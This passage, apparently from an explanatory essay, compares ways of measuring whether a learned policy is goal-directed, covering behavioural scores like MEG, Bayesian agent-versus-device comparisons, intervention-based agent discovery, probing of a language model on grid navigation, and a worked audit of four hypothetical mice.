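The most serious objection to all these measures is that they don't measure how a policy chooses its actions. One mouse might consider where each step would lead and pick the best, while another looks up the same step in a stored table. Information cost, mutual information and MEG depend only on the action probabilities and the states visited, so the two mice get identical scores. If having a goal means representing an outcome and choosing actions because they lead to it, these scores can't show whether a policy has a goal.

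A behaviourist reply draws on Dennett's intentional stance, the idea behind MEG, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If the table and the planner would act alike in every situation, attributing a goal is equally useful for both, and on this view there is no further fact about which one really has it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give the example of the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. The description "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, whereas a mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights.

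This reply works only if the two systems would act alike in every situation, but an evaluator sees only some situations. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes an agent in a corridor that has to collect a key at one end and then open a door at the other. The agent always starts near the key, so whenever it is far along the corridor, it already has the key. A policy can therefore ignore the key and go by location alone. On the usual route, it behaves just like a policy that checks for the key, and the two have the same information cost and the same MEG. If both start beside the door without the key, the policy that goes by location heads for the door and fails, while the one that checks goes back for the key.

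In Suau's experiments, agents trained with one common form of policy gradient failed when they left their usual routes, while agents trained with another form could still manage. The second form subtracts the average value of a state from the value of each action. Since the training method affects the kind of policy an agent learns, an evaluator can't assume that a good score on the usual route will carry over to other routes.

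### Comparing goals with reflexes

MEG compares a goal only with random action, so a goal can score high even when a simple reflex predicts the behaviour just as well. Orseau and colleagues compare goals with reflexes directly. A "device" description maps recent inputs to an action. An "agent" description specifies a goal and predicts that the system takes a best action for it, except for a certain share of mistakes. They give the two families of descriptions even prior odds, calculate the average probability that each family assigns to the observed actions, and apply Bayes' rule.

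They tested it on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and the type of cell in front of it. The agent descriptions could use any of the four balloons as the goal. The table gives the negative log-probability of each path in nats, so lower numbers mean better predictions:

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
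| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path is evidence for a goal by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. The slow route is stronger evidence because it is longer and the balloon is hard to reach. A fair choice among four moves gives 138.6 nats for the random path, so neither description does better than chance. The result for the path that changes balloons depends on what we count as an agent. The figure of 30.3 nats allows for an occasional change of goal. With a single fixed goal, the figure rises to 92.1 nats and the device description fits better. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the resulting probability subjective.

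The choice of devices matters just as much. If any computer program counts as a device and is penalized only for its length, a device can contain a complete planner. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most a fixed length to the description. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider weighting programs by their running time, which increases the penalty on a device that contains a planner.

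*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. First, when a system makes only a single two-way choice, its behaviour is already so simple that citing a goal can't shorten the description. Second, the method uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it can't separate goals from accidents. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water.

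### Changing the world and watching the policy

Kenton and colleagues instead count a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but ice sends it the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. Left becomes the better choice if the cheese is usually on the left or if the ice reverses 75% of moves, but if both change, right is better again. A mouse that adapts correctly to all four combinations is responding to the effects of its choice. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe became wider.

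The method can also separate ends from means. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. The mouse's position therefore mattered only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these comparisons into an algorithm that uses the results of interventions to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them. The proof that the algorithm makes no mistakes assumes that agents choose optimally after every intervention and that interventions can set any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes. Few trained policies would meet the first condition.

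The system must be able to discover the change, for example through repeated trials. A thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a frozen reinforcement-learning policy is generally not an agent, while the process that trained it is. The table and the planner therefore differ if the planner can update its model of the world, but the table together with whoever filled it in may still count as an agent.

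MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, object that the algorithm depends on labelling some variables, such as the chance of slipping, as mechanisms. The same mouse counts as an agent only with those labels. The algorithm also gives only a yes-or-no answer, while MEG gives a degree. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes the labels more concrete by treating the parameters of each function in the model as its mechanism. For a neural network policy, these would be the network's weights. MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG's main drawback is that its result may not hold outside the situations measured, and they suggest calculating it under interventions.

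### Looking inside a language model

We could also examine how a policy works internally. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this won't make the measurement objective. Behavioural measures depend on assumptions about what counts as a goal or an agent, and internal measures depend on how we interpret internal states. They discuss a study that trains classifiers to distinguish the activations of models trained with sparse and dense loss functions, on the assumption that sparse losses produce goal-directedness. Such a classifier could work well without detecting goals. Their argument is stronger against a single absolute score than against a comparison in which we fix the goal, the variables and the expected result beforehand.

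*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined both approaches in a study of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a complete text map of a grid and chose one move at a time toward a goal square. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and ranged from open floors to mazes. For each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

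The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. But reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference across 300 pairs of grids. A policy that merely preferred certain directions would probably have done better in some orientations than others.

Arghal and colleagues then added keys to the test. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. In another grid with two equally short paths, it picked up a useless key on one of them 67% of the time. If we treat this as a single choice between the paths, the divergence from an even split is only 0.061 nats. A well-designed test can therefore clearly show a competing attraction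 that adds very little to the total KL penalty.

The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. Before the model reasoned about its move, a probe could identify the contents of about 70% to 75% of the squares. Its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. After the model reasoned, probes were less accurate on the map, but their accuracy on the next move rose from 42% to 66%.

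The probes can help separate mistaken beliefs from a weak goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the map decoded from the activations. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map. A model that pursues its goal using an inaccurate map gets a low return, and its MEG for that goal can be low too.

The decoded maps predicted the model's moves less well than the true grids did. Averaged over grid sizes, 83% of moves were optimal on the decoded maps and 87% on the true grids. Many moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map were optimal on the true grid, so decoding errors by the probe probably made some good moves look wrong. A useful control would randomly shift the agent and goal on the true grid by the same distances that the probe misplaced them, and measure how many of the suboptimal moves this explains.

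Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by copying in activations from a run where the agent or goal was in a different place. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers always changed it, but copying all the layers' activations for the map's text is nearly the same as giving the model the other map. The probes therefore show what information the model contains, but we don't yet know which parts of that information it uses to choose a move.

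### A worked audit

We can now combine the checks for four mice that behaved identically in training. The cheese was always on the right and a lamp was always blue. Each mouse pressed the right-hand button every time and earned a return of 1. Each mouse's policy has a KL divergence of 0.693 nats from a uniform reference, all of which is needed to earn that return.

- The planner sees the cheese and uses a model of the buttons, which it can update, to decide which one to press.
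- The rule-follower has a stored rule to press the button on the side where it sees the cheese.
- The lamp-follower presses right when the lamp is blue and left when it is red.
- The right-presser always presses right.

One test is to change the reward location. We put the cheese on either side at random, set the lamp independently, and measure the frozen policies again. If the number tracks the cheese, the return and the required KL stay the same and β stays positive. The planner and the rule-follower pass. The other two now have a return of 0, and all 0.693 nats become remaining KL. We shouldn't move the cheese to the left in every episode, because the right-presser would then have the worst possible return and its required KL would still be 0.693 nats. If a policy has no input that reveals where the reward is, we have to retrain it, and the result is then about the training process.

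Relabeling the actions gives two tests. The first renames the buttons in both the policy and the environment. This should change nothing, so any difference points to an error in the measurement. (Adding a duplicate button does change the KL divergence.) The second test swaps what the buttons do and lets the mice observe the new arrangement. If a policy chooses buttons for their effects, its return recovers. The planner's return recovers, but the rule-follower now steps away from the cheese every time. Its required KL divergence is still 0.693 nats, with a negative β.

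**Vary the information price.** Train policies at two prices, α₁ and a lower α₂, with the cheese on either side at random. Let J₁ and J₂ be their returns and C₁ and C₂ their information costs. If each policy is the best one at its own price, neither can gain by switching to the other, so when C₂ is greater than C₁,

α₂ ≤ (J₂ − J₁)/(C₂ − C₁) ≤ α₁

When the penalty coefficient falls from α₁ = 1.443 to α₂ = 0.5, the soft-optimal mouse's return rises by 0.364 and its KL divergence by 0.410 nats, a ratio of 0.89. A ratio below α₂ means that some of the second policy's divergence adds too little return to justify the penalty, as when a language model learns a habitual greeting. A ratio above α₁ means that training with the higher coefficient stopped short of the optimum. The designer has to fix the coefficient for this test, because a preset entropy target would hold the divergence constant. Placing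 the cheese at random also matters, because a mouse trained with cheese only on the right would pass by learning to press right.

Changing the reference policy helps show whether the KL divergence comes from tracking the cheese. With the cheese and lamp still random, we can measure the divergence from each policy's own average, and then from a default that depends on the lamp but not the cheese. If the divergence comes from tracking the cheese, it remains under both references. The right-presser's divergence falls to zero under the first, and the lamp-follower's falls to zero under the second. A pretrained reference is less useful here because it may already go toward the cheese.

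| Mouse | Return, cheese and lamp random | Required cost | Cost against own average | Cost against lamp-only default | Return after button swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 |
| Rule-follower | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | −1 |
| Lamp-follower | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Right-presser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Throughout these tests, all four frozen mice have the same KL penalty against a uniform reference, 0.693 nats, so you can't tell them apart by that number alone.

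A rule-follower with a second set of rules for swapped buttons would recover just as the planner does, so it could still pass. But each further independent change that can be either made or not made doubles the number of rule sets it needs, so 20 such changes would take about a million sets. An auditor can exploit this by choosing combinations of changes at random after training has ended, when no one can add matching rules.
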